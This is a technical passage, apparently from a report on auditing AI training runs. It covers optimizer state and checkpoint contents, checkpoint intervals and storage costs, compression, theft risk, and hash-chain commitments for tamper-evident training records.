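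The chip test is less conclusive, because a chip that fails once in several weeks may pass every test. A clean result therefore doesn't prove tampering. The number of unexplained steps can help, but the partners would need to know how many to expect. Zhou and colleagues found 21 faulty machines but didn't give the total number they monitored, so the normal rate can't be calculated from their figure.

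The partners should therefore agree before training on what to do about a mismatch that nobody can explain. They could accept the step if the difference is small enough, or return to the last matching checkpoint and retrain from there. Retraining is safer but takes more compute. For Open-1B, going back to step 40,000 would have meant repeating about half the run.

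## Optimizer state and the contents of a checkpoint

A training run can return to an earlier checkpoint, to replay a segment or undo a hardware error, only if the checkpoint holds the complete state of the run. Developers who publish a model usually publish just the weights. These are enough to use the model, but in a run like Open-1B's they are only a fifth of the data needed for the next training step.

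### The AdamW update

Open-1B uses AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. In the form common today, each step changes a single weight θ as follows:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

m̂ = m ÷ (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v ÷ (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θ ← θ − η · m̂ ÷ (√v̂ + ε) − ηλθ

- g is the gradient for this weight on the current batch.
- m is the running average of past gradients, and v is the running average of their squares.
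- β₁ and β₂ set how much of each old average survives a step. Open-1B uses 0.9 and 0.95.
- t is the number of updates so far, including this one.
- η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
- λ is the weight decay, which pulls the weight slightly towards zero.

The third line is the bias correction. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. After one step m is 0.1g, and dividing by 1 − 0.9 restores it to g.

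Loshchilov and Hutter proposed AdamW, which applies weight decay directly to the weights, because common libraries added the decay to the gradient. In those libraries, the decay passed through both of Adam's moving averages, m and v, and weights with large gradients shrank less than the others. The libraries often called this method "weight decay" too, so a record that lists only "Adam, weight decay 0.1" doesn't specify which update rule the run used. The two rules also produce different values of m and v.

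### One weight, with and without its averages

Late in a run, when t is in the thousands and the bias correction has no effect, a weight might have averages m = 0.01 and v = 0.0001 and a new gradient of −0.001. With Open-1B's settings, m becomes 0.0089 and v becomes 0.00009505. The square root of v is about 0.00975, so m̂ ÷ √v̂ is +0.91, and the optimizer lowers the weight by 0.91η. Raising the weight would have reduced the loss on this batch, but the earlier gradients were larger and had the opposite sign.

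Restarting from the weights alone means setting Adam's m, v and t to zero. After the same gradient and bias correction, m̂ is −0.001 and v̂ is 0.000001. The ratio m̂/√v̂ is −1, so the weight rises by η instead of falling. Losing only part of the optimizer state also changes the update.

| What the restart restores | New m | New v | m̂ ÷ √v̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both averages and the counter | 0.0089 | 0.00009505 | +0.91 |
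| Both averages, counter back at zero | 0.0089 | 0.00009505 | +2.04 |
| Second average and counter only | −0.0001 | 0.00009505 | −0.01 |
| First average and counter only | 0.0089 | 0.00000005 | +39.8 |
| None of them | −0.0001 | 0.00000005 | −1.00 |

If a replay starts with Adam's moment estimates and step count reset to zero, every weight with a gradient well above ε moves by the full learning rate at the first step, because the update ratio is just the gradient divided by its own size. Almost every weight in the model then differs from the original run.

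An auditor can't work out the averages from the weights either, because comparing the weights before and after a step gives at best the ratio of m̂ to √v̂.

With Open-1B's settings, both bias-correction factors round to exactly 1 in 64-bit arithmetic after about 730 updates. From then on, an optimizer step counter that is off by ten gives the same weights, but resetting it to zero more than doubles the next update.

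### What a complete checkpoint holds

To decide whether an item belongs in the checkpoint, one can ask what would diverge without it.

| Item | What diverges if it is missing | When the replay first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | every gradient | first step |
| Both running averages | nearly every update | first step |
| Update counter | the bias correction | first step, if the counter restarts at zero |
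| Random generator states | dropout masks and other draws | first step that draws a number |
| Data cursor | the tokens in the batch | first step |
| Schedule position, in steps or tokens | learning rate and batch size | usually the first step |
| Loss scale, and steps since it last changed | which updates the program skips | possibly hundreds of steps later |
| Updates still to skip after a spike | whether the next updates happen | only if the checkpoint falls inside a skipped stretch |
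| Recent history that a rule depends on | which updates the rule limits | next unusually large update |
| Buffers that the model or training code changes | anything that reads them | depends on the buffer |
| Averaged copy of the weights | the published model, if it is that copy | end of the run |

The loss scale is easy to forget because a wrong value may do no harm at first. The scale is normally a power of two, and multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent. Two such scales therefore give the same gradient after unscaling, bit for bit, until one pushes a number out of the format's range. A replay with the wrong scale might match the original run for hundreds of steps, then skip an update that the original applied.

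Open-1B's spike rule also needs a counter for the number of updates still to skip. If Gensyn saved its checkpoints at multiples of 100, none fell inside either of the run's two stretches of skipped updates, so the counter was zero in every checkpoint.

*Counter* can also mean either the number of steps attempted or the number of updates applied. *CropCop* (2026) describes a small image model for plant diseases, trained on a platform that limits session length. Its checkpoints include most of the items in the table and a fingerprint of the configuration. The program skipped ten updates because of loss scaling and did not advance the optimizer-dependent state on those steps. The two counts therefore differ by ten, so the checkpoint should hold both.

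The program in *CropCop* wrote checkpoints only between updates, so it never had to store a half-finished gradient sum. It wrote each checkpoint to a temporary file and renamed the file at the end, so a crash during saving couldn't leave a partial checkpoint that looked valid.

Buffers are arrays that a model keeps alongside its weights but that the optimizer doesn't update, such as a running mean of past inputs. PyTorch's standard saving function leaves out any buffer that the programmer has marked as non-persistent. That is fine for a fixed table that the program rebuilds at startup, but it loses information if training changes the buffer. *torchtest2* (2026), a tool that checks PyTorch models, restores a model's saved state before each check. A third review found that the tool wasn't restoring non-persistent buffers, and its developers didn't fix this until the seventh version.

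A checkpoint can leave out anything that the program recomputes from other saved items. Open-1B recalculates the spacing of its 8-bit grid from the weights at every step, so its checkpoints don't need to include the spacing. Gensyn first treated the spacing as a trainable parameter, and a checkpoint of that version would have needed the spacing and the optimizer's two running averages for it.

The data cursor is usually tiny, but it has to cover every GPU in the cluster. Böther and colleagues merge the cursors from all GPUs into one, because when the cluster size changes, a GPU may take over part of the data stream that another GPU was reading.

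### Exact numbers and their size

The checkpoint must store each number at the precision that training uses. Donaghy and colleagues keep Open-1B's weights in bfloat16 and both averages in 32-bit floating point. At each step the optimizer converts the weight and its gradient to 32 bits, computes the whole update at that precision, and rounds the weight back to 16 bits. The weight carries over to the next step only in its 16-bit form, so saving it in that form loses nothing.

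Saving the averages in 16 bits would lose precision. In bfloat16, 0.0089 becomes about 0.00891 and 0.00009505 becomes about 0.0000949, which changes the ratio in the worked example from 0.913 to 0.915. The older 16-bit format, float16, would do much worse. The median norm of Open-1B's gradient was 0.129 across 1.61 billion weights, so a typical entry was about 0.000003 and its square about 0.00000000001. The smallest positive number in float16 is about 0.00000006, so nearly all of the second average would be rounded to zero.

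The averages also sometimes change when the weights don't. Near 0.02, a typical size for a weight at the start of Open-1B's training, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. At the end of the run the learning rate was 0.000045, so an update of 0.91η would have been about 0.00004. That is less than half the gap, so the weight would have rounded back to its old value while both averages changed.

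These formats give the size of a checkpoint.

| Part | Bytes per weight | Open-1B | One trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3.2 GB | 2 TB |
| First average | 4 | 6.4 GB | 4 TB |
| Second average | 4 | 6.4 GB | 4 TB |
| Total | 10 | 16.1 GB | 10 TB |

The cursor, counters and generator states add very little to a checkpoint's size. The trillion-weight figures assume Open-1B's number formats. Many training programs keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights and compute with a 16-bit version. Their checkpoints need 12 bytes per weight. If the developer publishes only the 16-bit weights, nobody can restart the run exactly, even with the optimizer's averages.

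### Optimizers with one average

Muon, an optimizer that several recent large models use, needs less state. It treats the weights of a layer as a matrix and keeps one running sum of gradients, the momentum. At each step it combines the momentum with the new gradient G, and then orthogonalizes the result, which makes the update about equally strong in every direction. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) gives this version:

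m ← μm + G

B = G + μm

O = NS₅(B)

Here μ sets how much of the old momentum is kept, and NS₅ stands for five Newton–Schulz iterations, each a round of matrix multiplications. The optimizer then rescales O, multiplies it by the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. The momentum m is the only optimizer state carried over to the next step, so a checkpoint with 16-bit weights and 32-bit momentum takes 6 bytes per weight instead of 10.

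Real models mix the two optimizers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using Muon for most of the model and AdamW for the embedding table, the prediction head (the final layer, which scores possible next tokens) and some small groups of weights. If Open-1B had done the same, its checkpoints would have shrunk from 16.1 GB to about 11.8 GB. The embedding table and prediction head hold a third of Open-1B's weights and would have taken up 45% of the smaller checkpoint.

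*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with additional large embedding tables, for which Adam would have greatly enlarged the optimizer state. DeepSeek trained those tables, the ordinary embeddings and the prediction head with a rule that stores only one momentum number per weight, and kept AdamW only for small non-matrix groups. It also applied Muon separately to each attention head's query and key weights, and the paper cites the reports on GLM 5 and Kimi K3 as further evidence for this variant. The momentum takes up the same space whether or not Muon is applied per head, so an auditor has to check the code to learn which version was used.

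Changing optimizers during a run requires state that the old checkpoint doesn't have. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) describes experiments that trained with Muon, loaded a checkpoint and continued with AdamW. For each weight, AdamW's second-moment average started from the larger of two estimates, one based on squared gradients and the other on squared momentum. To make such a switch replayable, the record must include either that procedure and its inputs or the averages it produced. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers* includes runs that used either Muon or AdamW at each step, chosen at random. A checkpoint from one of those runs needs the state of both optimizers and of the random number generator used to choose between them.

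### Finding state that nobody listed

Engineers can forget an item, and a checkpoint with a missing item may load without an error. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Checkpointing and Deterministic Training for Deep Learning*, describe a tool called DETrain that searches the training program for missing state. It works in five steps:

1. Run the program briefly and record its main operations.
2. Mark every variable that the program computes before the checkpoint and uses after it.
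3. Cross off the variables that the checkpoint already saves.
4. For each one left, trace back the variables that went into it, stopping at anything saved.
5. Save the small items, such as generator states, and regenerate the large ones.

Suppose a program shuffles its dataset at the start of each epoch by rearranging the order left by the previous epoch. After seven epochs the order depends on all seven shuffles, but the developer's checkpoint contains only the model. DETrain detects that later steps need the shuffled data and recreates it by rerunning only the seven shuffles, so it doesn't need to store a copy.

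Xu and colleagues tested DETrain on 29 models, including BERT, an early language model. They trained each model twice from the beginning and resumed it from four arbitrary checkpoints, and all six runs ended with the same weights. The PyTorch checkpoints grew by about 10 KB. Some TensorFlow checkpoints grew by about a gigabyte, partly because TensorFlow creates a separate random generator for every random operation and DETrain saved them all. Training took about 15% longer in PyTorch and 46% longer in TensorFlow.

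The experiments used a single GPU with 16 GB of memory, so they don't cover cluster-wide state such as the cursors of many data loaders. No later tool seems to do the same analysis for large language models. OpGuard, from Zhou and colleagues, restores a run's full state before a comparison but doesn't search the program for state that the checkpoint lacks.

Developers can instead test whether a run resumes exactly by repeating steps from a checkpoint and comparing hashes, as Gensyn did when it restarted Open-1B. *ZOCheck* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a checkpointing system for fine-tuning that estimates gradients from changes in the loss. The test hashed all the weights after every step and found a bitwise match with an uninterrupted run, even after three failures. Hashing the weights was enough because the test used plain gradient descent, which keeps no averages. A test with AdamW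 would also need to hash the optimizer's running averages.

This kind of test can miss state that matters only later, such as a loss scale or a history of update sizes. It is therefore worth repeating across a change of batch size, the end of an epoch and a skipped update, and on a different number of GPUs.

### Recovery, release and replay

Developers use the word *checkpoint* for files with three different purposes.

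| | Recovery | Release | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | continue after a failure | let others use the model | let another party repeat a segment |
| Contents | full state, or nearly | weights, often in fewer bits | full state, exactly as in training |
| Must load on | the original cluster | ordinary machines | the auditor's machines, perhaps years later |
| Useful until | a newer sound checkpoint exists | people stop using the model | the audits are over |

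A recovery checkpoint can be slightly wrong, because the developers only need training to continue well. *Checkmate* (2025) describes a recovery system that keeps a copy of the state on spare machines. In a test on an image model, the copy matched the original to the eighth decimal place. That standard would be far too loose for Open-1B. A typical entry in its second average is around 0.00000000001, so a copy with zeros throughout that average would look nearly perfect.

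The newest recovery checkpoint may also contain errors from an unnoticed hardware fault. A checksum won't detect errors that were already in the state when the program captured it, because it only confirms that the stored bytes match what was captured. *SCOUT* (2026), which replays selected computations to find faulty chips, resumes training only from checkpoints that those replays support.

A checkpoint used for replay has to load on whatever machines the auditor has. *Goku* (2025), a paper on a family of video models, describes checkpoints that contain the weights, an averaged copy of the weights, the optimizer state and the random states. The storage software can load a checkpoint onto more or fewer GPUs than saved it. One reason the paper gives for saving all this is to debug problems, including those caused by malicious attacks.

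An audit that compared only the weights could miss such an attack. In the worked example, suppose an insider changes m from 0.01 to 0.02 just before the cluster saves the checkpoint at the end of a segment. The weights in that checkpoint are still correct, so the segment's replay matches. The next segment's replay starts from the altered average, so it matches too. Over the following steps, the altered average moves the weight an extra 0.9η, then 0.81η and so on, about 9η in total if v stays the same. At Open-1B's peak learning rate, this is about 0.004, a fifth of the typical size of a weight at the start of training. Comparing the averages as well would expose the change at the first checkpoint, where the replay gives 0.01 and the file contains 0.02.

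## How often to save checkpoints, and what storage costs

An auditor can start a replay only from a complete state that the developer saved, and each saved state takes up storage for as long as the partners want to be able to audit the run. The checkpoint interval, k, is the number of training steps between consecutive checkpoints, which is also the length of a segment. For Open-1B, k is 100.

### What the interval controls

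To check a single step, an auditor loads the last checkpoint before it and re-runs the steps in between. For step 40,050 of Open-1B, the auditor starts at step 40,000 and repeats about 50 steps. With a checkpoint every k steps, the auditor re-runs about k/2 steps on average.

Auditors can replay different segments at the same time, so a run of T steps with a checkpoint every k steps allows up to T/k replays in parallel. They can't split a single segment among themselves, because each step starts from the result of the one before.

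With step hashing switched on, Donaghy and colleagues measured 40,000 tokens per second for Open-1B on one machine with eight GPUs. If a single GPU runs at an eighth of that speed, it needs about 16 minutes to replay a step in the main phase and 26 hours to replay a segment. The 42 or so segments of the late phase take twice as long, so auditors with 810 GPUs, one per segment, could replay the whole run in a little over two days. If Gensyn had saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, auditors could have used only 81 GPUs at once, and the replay would have taken about three weeks.

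The total GPU time would be about 22,000 hours in both cases, less than the 32,000 hours the original run took, because a single GPU doesn't lose time to Gensyn's slow network.

### Totals and prices

A run of T steps that saves every k steps keeps about T/k checkpoints. For Open-1B, that is 810 checkpoints of 16.1 GB each, or 13 TB in total. Saving every step would have taken 1,300 TB.

Suppose a frontier model has one trillion weights and trains for 100,000 steps on 20,000 GPUs over 100 days. Each step then takes 86 seconds, and a checkpoint takes up 10 TB in Open-1B's number formats. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, the computing costs $120 million, or $1,200 per step. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, which is close to list prices for ordinary cloud storage, keeping a terabyte for two years costs $480.

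| Run | Checkpoints | Total size | Storage for two years | Share of computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B, k = 100 | 810 | 13 TB | $6,300 | 8% |
| Hypothetical run, k = 1,000 | 100 | 1 PB | $480,000 | 0.4% |
| Hypothetical run, k = 100 | 1,000 | 10 PB | $4.8 million | 4% |

All the prices in the table are assumptions, and a partner with its own data centre might pay much less. If a run cost ten times as much to compute and its checkpoints were the same size, the shares would be a tenth as large. Storage is a small expense compared with the run itself, but several million dollars is enough to make k worth choosing carefully.

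### The cheapest interval

Frequent checkpoints cost more to store, while infrequent ones make each audit longer. Suppose the auditors carry out a audits and replay one segment in each. The total cost is

cost = (T ÷ k) · B · p + a · k · c

- T is the number of training steps in the run.
- k is the checkpoint interval in steps.
- B is the size of one checkpoint in terabytes.
- p is the price of storing a terabyte for as long as the partners keep the record.
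- a is the number of audits.
- c is the cost of re-running one step.

The first term falls as k grows, and the second rises. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero, that is, where TBp/k² = ac. This gives

k = √(TBp ÷ (ac))

For the hypothetical run with ten audits, TBp = 100,000 × 10 × $480 = $480 million, and ac = 10 × $1,200 = $12,000. The ratio is 40,000, and its square root is 200.

| k | Storage | Ten audits | Total |
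|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $9.6 million | $0.6 million | $10.2 million |
| 100 | $4.8 million | $1.2 million | $6.0 million |
| 200 | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $4.8 million |
| 400 | $1.2 million | $4.8 million | $6.0 million |
| 1,000 | $0.5 million | $12.0 million | $12.5 million |

The two costs are always equal at the cheapest interval. The square root dampens the effect of errors in the prices. If storage cost four times as much, the best interval would only double. Archive storage, at an assumed $1 per terabyte per month, would shorten it to about 45 steps, though archives can take hours to return a file. For Open-1B, at the same prices, Gensyn's interval of 100 would be the cheapest if auditors replayed about 63 segments.

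The formula treats every audit as equally useful, however long the segment. That suits audits with a specific target, such as a spike in the loss or an intervention that nobody approved, but not audits that re-run a fixed share of the whole run, which need the same compute however the developer divides the steps. If auditors replay every segment, a equals T/k and the second term becomes Tc, the full $120 million, at any k.

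For audits of that kind, cost alone would favour very few checkpoints, but more frequent checkpoints make each segment quicker to replay. A segment of 200 steps takes 4.8 hours on all 20,000 GPUs. An auditor with 1,000 GPUs of the same type would need at least four days to replay it, and 20 days to replay a segment at k = 1,000.

The interval between checkpoints can vary during the run. Saving a checkpoint just before and just after each intervention lets an auditor replay only the steps around the change. Ten interventions would add at most 200 TB to the hypothetical run's record, which would cost at most $96,000 to store for two years.

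### Saving to recover from failures

Developers already save checkpoints often, because machines fail and a restart loses all the work since the last save. They choose the interval by a different calculation, known as the Young/Daly rule. Let δ be the time that a save holds up training, M the mean time between failures and τ the time between saves. Saving uses up a fraction δ/τ of the run. A failure strikes, on average, halfway between two saves, so failures waste a further fraction τ/(2M). The sum is smallest when

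τ = √(2δM)

The best recent data come from Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which analyzes the cluster that trained Solar Open, a Korean model with 102 billion weights. The run used 480 GPUs and broke down about once every 56 hours. In the longest phase, a save took about 18 seconds, so the rule gives a best interval of 45 minutes. The team saved every 134 minutes and lost about 2.2% of its time to saves and repeated work, compared with 1.3% at the best interval. In a later phase, the team saved every 82 minutes, and the time lost was within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum.

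The rule assumes that failures are equally likely at any moment, but the stops on Solar Open didn't follow that pattern. The run lost an average of 0.98 hours of work per stop across 23 abnormal stops. In some, operators ended the session three to six minutes after a save, while unexpected failures later in the interval lost two to three hours of work. Lablup therefore treats the calculated intervals only as reference points. The rule also leaves out restart time, which averaged 33 minutes for loading alone. According to *SPARe* (2026), a paper on training with more than 100,000 GPUs, developers need a different formula once restarts waste more time than lost work does.

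Ling-1T, a model with a trillion weights, is closer to the frontier in size. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes a 48-minute interval between saves, which the developers calculated with what they call a simple strategy. They had cut the save time from 269 seconds to 30, mainly by storing the description of the checkpoint's layout instead of rebuilding it at each save. They report that saving took 2.43% of training time before this change and 0.82% after it. Those shares imply a save about every three hours before the change and every hour after it, not every 48 minutes. Under the Young/Daly rule, the interval also falls threefold when the save time falls ninefold, so the team's strategy may resemble that rule. The team may have shortened the interval to 48 minutes later.

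DeepSeek saved even more often, typically every five minutes on the cluster described in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024). The program copied the state to ordinary memory and wrote it to disk while training continued.

| Run | Time between saves | Time per save | What the developers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open, 102 billion weights | 82 to 199 minutes | 18 to 32 seconds | storage grew by about 510 TB in 55 days |
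| Ling-1T, one trillion weights | 48 minutes | 30 seconds | not reported |
| DeepSeek's cluster, 2024 | about 5 minutes | a few seconds | not reported |
| Open-1B, 1.61 billion weights | about 47 minutes in the main phase | not reported | every checkpoint, all public |

Larger clusters need shorter intervals because failures become more frequent in proportion to the number of GPUs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per GPU, the hypothetical run would stop every 2.5 hours. With a 30-second save, the rule gives an interval of about 12 minutes, or roughly nine steps.

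The hypothetical run would therefore save checkpoints about 20 times as often as its audits require. If the developer saved every eight steps, it could keep one checkpoint in 25 for the auditors and delete the rest. Audits add almost nothing to the work of saving, but they require the developer to keep many more checkpoints. For recovery alone, the developer needs only the last few. Three checkpoints would take 30 TB, while keeping one every 200 steps would take 5 PB.

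Solar Open's developers seem to have kept far more than three. Over the 55 days, Lablup counted 523 saves of about 1.3 TB each, or 680 TB in all. Storage in use, which was mostly checkpoints, grew by 510 TB. At least some developers can evidently afford to keep hundreds of checkpoints of a 100-billion-weight model, even without planning a replay.

### Compressing checkpoints

Successive checkpoints of a model are similar, so a developer can store one in full and only the differences for the next. Comparing their bits directly may not save much space, because numbers that are almost equal can have very different bits. In one 16-bit format, the number 1 and its nearest neighbour below differ in 11 bits, much as 1,000 and 999 differ in every digit.

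*ULPack* (Srinivasan Ashok, 2026) avoids this by numbering the values a format can hold in order of size and storing how many places each weight has moved. Small weights usually move more places than large ones, because small values lie closer together in the format. The program can therefore use the old weight, which is also available during decompression, to predict how much space the difference will need. Decompression restores every bit exactly.

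| Model and number format | Steps between checkpoints | Size after compression |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, bfloat16, late in training | 1,000 | 33% |
| BLOOM, bfloat16 | 5,000 | 53% |
| BLOOM, bfloat16 | 10,000 | 57% |
| Pythia 70M, float16 | 1,000 | 60% |
| MultiBERTs, 32-bit | 20,000 | 79% |

The BLOOM figures come from one of the model's many files. In that file, checkpoints compress better when they are closer together, so saving every 5,000 steps instead of every 10,000 multiplies the stored total by 1.85 rather than 2. Checkpoints also compress better later in training, when the weights change less. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reports a similar result with the simpler bit comparison, which reduced late checkpoints of a 6.7-billion-weight model to 38% of their original size.

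These ratios overstate the savings for replay, however, because both papers compressed only the weights. The weights are a fifth of the data in Open-1B's checkpoints, so shrinking them to a third of their size would save about 13% of the total. The rest is the optimizer's two running averages, and Srinivasan Ashok lists optimizer state as untested.

The averages will probably compress badly. With Open-1B's settings, only 0.003% of the first average and 0.6% of the second remains after 100 steps, so the previous checkpoint holds little information about the next one. The averages are also 32-bit numbers, and in the 32-bit test, 82% of the compressed file was low-order digits that look random and that the program copies unchanged. If the averages shrank to 80% of their size, which seems optimistic, Open-1B's 13 TB would become about 9 TB.

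When checkpoints are stored as differences, an auditor who wants to read one has to decompress every earlier one back to the last full copy, and a damaged file makes those after it unreadable. Saving a full copy at regular intervals limits both problems. The program is also about ten times slower than ZipNN, a rival compressor, though that matters little for an archive.

Other methods shrink checkpoints much further by discarding information. *BitSnap* (2025) describes a system that drops some of the numbers and stores the others less precisely. *LayerCheck* (2026), a system for fine-tuning, saves only the layers that have changed meaningfully, and used on average 17 times less storage than an existing system that also saves only changes. These methods may be adequate for recovery, but they don't work for bitwise replay, because a starting state that lacks small changes doesn't match the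 recorded hash and leads to different weights from the first step.

### Deleting checkpoints and recomputing them

If a replay matches the original run bit for bit, a developer can delete a checkpoint and recompute it later. Suppose Gensyn kept only every tenth checkpoint of Open-1B, which would take 1.3 TB, and an auditor wanted the state at step 40,700. The auditor would load the checkpoint from step 40,000, re-run 700 steps and compare the hash of the result with the one Gensyn published for step 40,700. A match would prove that the recomputed state is the deleted one. Hashes for every step take a few megabytes, so there is no reason to delete them.

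Srivastava and colleagues rely on the same principle. Their trainer keeps hashes of the checkpoints, and an auditor who doubts the result trains the model again and compares hashes. They estimate that comparing the weights themselves at every step would need more than 140 times as much storage.

The hypothetical run could keep a checkpoint every 100 steps for the latest 10,000 steps, and every 1,000 steps before that. By the end it would hold 190 checkpoints, or 1.9 PB instead of 10 PB, which would save $3.9 million over two years. Recomputing a deleted checkpoint would take 500 steps on average and cost $600,000. If the auditors needed seven or more deleted checkpoints, recomputing them would cost more than deleting them had saved.

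Recomputing a deleted checkpoint fails if the original run contained an error that the replay doesn't repeat. Suppose a chip made an undetected error at step 40,300. A replay from step 40,000 would diverge there. If the developer had deleted the checkpoints for steps 40,400 to 40,900, an auditor couldn't recover the states after the error or check the 700 steps before the next saved checkpoint, at step 41,000. An insider could use one apparent hardware fault to hide what they did in those steps.

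The developer should delete a checkpoint only after an auditor has replayed the segments before and after it and both matched. Replaying every segment takes as much compute as the run, so in practice the developer would have to keep most checkpoints from a large run. The developer and auditor could replay segments while the run continues, delete the checkpoints this confirms, and keep everything around steps that failed to match. If a run can only be reproduced within a tolerance, a deleted checkpoint can't be recovered exactly, because the recomputed state will never match the recorded hash.

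### Writing and moving the data

Writing speed limits how quickly a developer can save a checkpoint, but it hardly limits an audit archive. *BitSnap* puts a GPT-3 checkpoint at 2.3 TB, which a single fast disk would take 11 minutes to write. Large clusters spread the work over many disks. Solar Open's 60 training machines wrote 1.3 TB in about 18 seconds, or roughly 70 GB per second. At that speed, 10 TB would take well over two minutes. Finishing in 30 seconds would require 333 GB per second, but Solar Open's storage could accept at most 250 GB per second.

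Even on that system, a typical write request took two seconds and spent 93% of that time in a queue, because most of the machines were writing at once. Lablup couldn't tell from its data where the queue formed. The problem didn't appear in tests on two to four machines, so a joint project should test its archive at full size before training starts. Checkpoint traffic can also slow training. In tests reported in *FFTrainer* (2025), it made training take 23% to 110% longer with two widely used programs.

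Copying the state out of the GPUs takes far less time. *GoCkpt* (2025) gives a speed of about 12 GB per second for an older type of link between a GPU and its host machine. At that speed, copying a checkpoint the size of Open-1B's would take a little over a second. The hypothetical run's 10 TB, spread evenly over 20,000 GPUs, is half a gigabyte per GPU. Training can therefore continue almost at once while the host machines write the data out in the background.

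The auditors' copy can be sent even more slowly. At k = 200, the hypothetical run produces one archive checkpoint every 4.8 hours, and sending 10 TB in that time requires a steady 0.6 GB per second. An ordinary 10-gigabit connection could handle this, so each partner could keep its own copy of the archive at its own site. A second copy protects the record if one partner loses or alters theirs, but it also gives thieves a second place to steal the model from.

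### The risk of theft

Many of the checkpoints in an archive are almost as valuable as the finished model. Donaghy and colleagues found that Open-1B's loss on text it had not trained on was 2.60 after 300 of the 400 billion tokens and 2.58 at the end. A thief who took any of the last 170 checkpoints would have had nearly the same pre-trained model. Theft matters little for Open-1B because Gensyn publishes it, but a frontier developer's weights may be its most valuable secret.

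The files are also easier to steal than their total size suggests, because a thief needs only the weights from one checkpoint. For the hypothetical model, those take up 2 TB, which a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in about four and a half hours. A thief who also took the running averages could continue the training from the same point.

Storing more checkpoints on the same system adds little security risk, because someone who can read one can probably read them all. The risk grows with the number of systems that hold a readable copy and the number of people who can access them. Each audit adds another system, since the auditor has to load a complete state somewhere. Shavit's trusted cluster would keep the auditors' copies in one place.

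The partners could also encrypt each archive checkpoint on the cluster and split the key between them, so that neither could open it alone. Either partner could then block an audit by withholding its half, so a third party might hold a spare. The few recent checkpoints used for recovery would have to stay readable on the cluster so that engineers can restart the run without waiting for the other partner's half.

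Another option is to keep fewer checkpoints. If auditors can recompute every step bit for bit, the record doesn't need to include any trained weights, and anyone who stole it would still have to pay to train the model again. But an auditor who wanted to check step 90,000 of the hypothetical run would first have to recompute all the earlier steps, which would cost about $108 million.

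## Hash chains and Merkle trees over the record

An auditor who recomputes a deleted checkpoint checks it against a hash in the training record, so the check is reliable only if nobody has altered the record. The hashes, settings and logs are ordinary files, which an engineer who can alter the weights can probably edit too. Hash chains and Merkle trees reduce the entire record to one 32-byte digest that changes if anybody edits any part of it, so a partner who holds a copy of the original digest can detect the edit.

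### Why the record has to be fixed during training

If the partners collect the record only at the end of the run, an insider who slips five undeclared documents into step 40,000 has weeks to add them to the data list and recalculate the hash of that batch so that a replay will match. If the other partner instead receives a digest of each entry within minutes, the insider has to decide at step 40,000 what the entry will contain. Listing the documents exposes them to anyone who compares the batch with the agreed data rule, and leaving them out makes a replay of that step fail.

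It also matters when the auditors choose which segments to re-run, because an insider who knew the choice in advance could tamper with the others. In *OVIG*, the provider posts a digest of its saved states after training, and only then do the auditors pick the segments to replay. The provider can't swap a saved state after seeing their choice, but it has the whole run to decide which sequence of states to commit to.

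Nguyen and colleagues fix the record earlier, at the end of every epoch, when the scientist hashes that epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the digest. A random number generated only afterward, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, selects the segments to check. The scientist keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest, so the disk never holds more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the selected segments. Nguyen and colleagues concede that revealing a fixed number of draws one epoch at a time has a weakness, presumably that a scientist who sees the last draw in the eighth epoch of ten could cheat in the final two without being checked.

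For the hypothetical trillion-weight run, keeping one segment in ten would shrink the archive from 5 PB to about 1 PB, but the partners could not go back to a deleted segment if they later became suspicious of it.

### Binding, hiding and salt

A commitment is a digest that fixes a value now so that its owner can reveal it later. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the two properties a commitment needs. It must be binding, meaning the owner can't later open it to a different value, and hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the value before it is opened.

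A plain SHA-256 digest is binding, but it hides only inputs that are too varied to guess, such as billions of weights. It does not hide a learning rate. If the partners publish the digest of "0.00045", a competitor can hash every value from 0.000001 to 0.01 in steps of 0.000001 and look for a match. That is 10,000 guesses, which a laptop finishes in under a second.

The remedy is a salt, a string of random bytes that the owner joins to the value before hashing:

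C = SHA-256(salt ‖ value)

The sign ‖ joins the two strings end to end. With a 32-byte salt, the competitor can still guess 0.00045 but can't confirm it. To open the commitment, the owner reveals the value and the salt, and anyone can recompute C. Each entry needs its own salt, since opening one entry would otherwise make all the others guessable. The salts mustn't come from the run's seed, because every auditor receives it. An owner who loses a salt can no longer open that entry.

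Document hashes need salts too if the corpus is confidential, because otherwise anyone who owns a copy of a book can hash it and look for the digest in a published list.

Joining fields into one string before hashing can weaken the binding if the format is ambiguous. Step 12 with batch 345 and step 123 with batch 45 both become "12345" and so have the same digest. Giving every field a fixed length removes the ambiguity.

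### The hash chain

In a hash chain, each link is the hash of the previous link joined to the new entry:

hₜ = SHA-256(hₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ)

The first link, h₀, is the digest of the starting state, the program and the settings. Each later link hₜ depends on hₜ₋₁, and therefore on every earlier entry, so the last link depends on the entire record.

A program can write most of an entry automatically.

| Content | When the program writes it | What it fixes |
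|---|---|---|
| Step number and tokens consumed | every step | position in the schedules |
| Digest of the batch | every step | the tokens, in order |
| Digests of the weights, optimizer state and gradient | every step | the result of the step |
| Settings in force, salted if secret | every step | learning rate, clipping threshold, loss scale |
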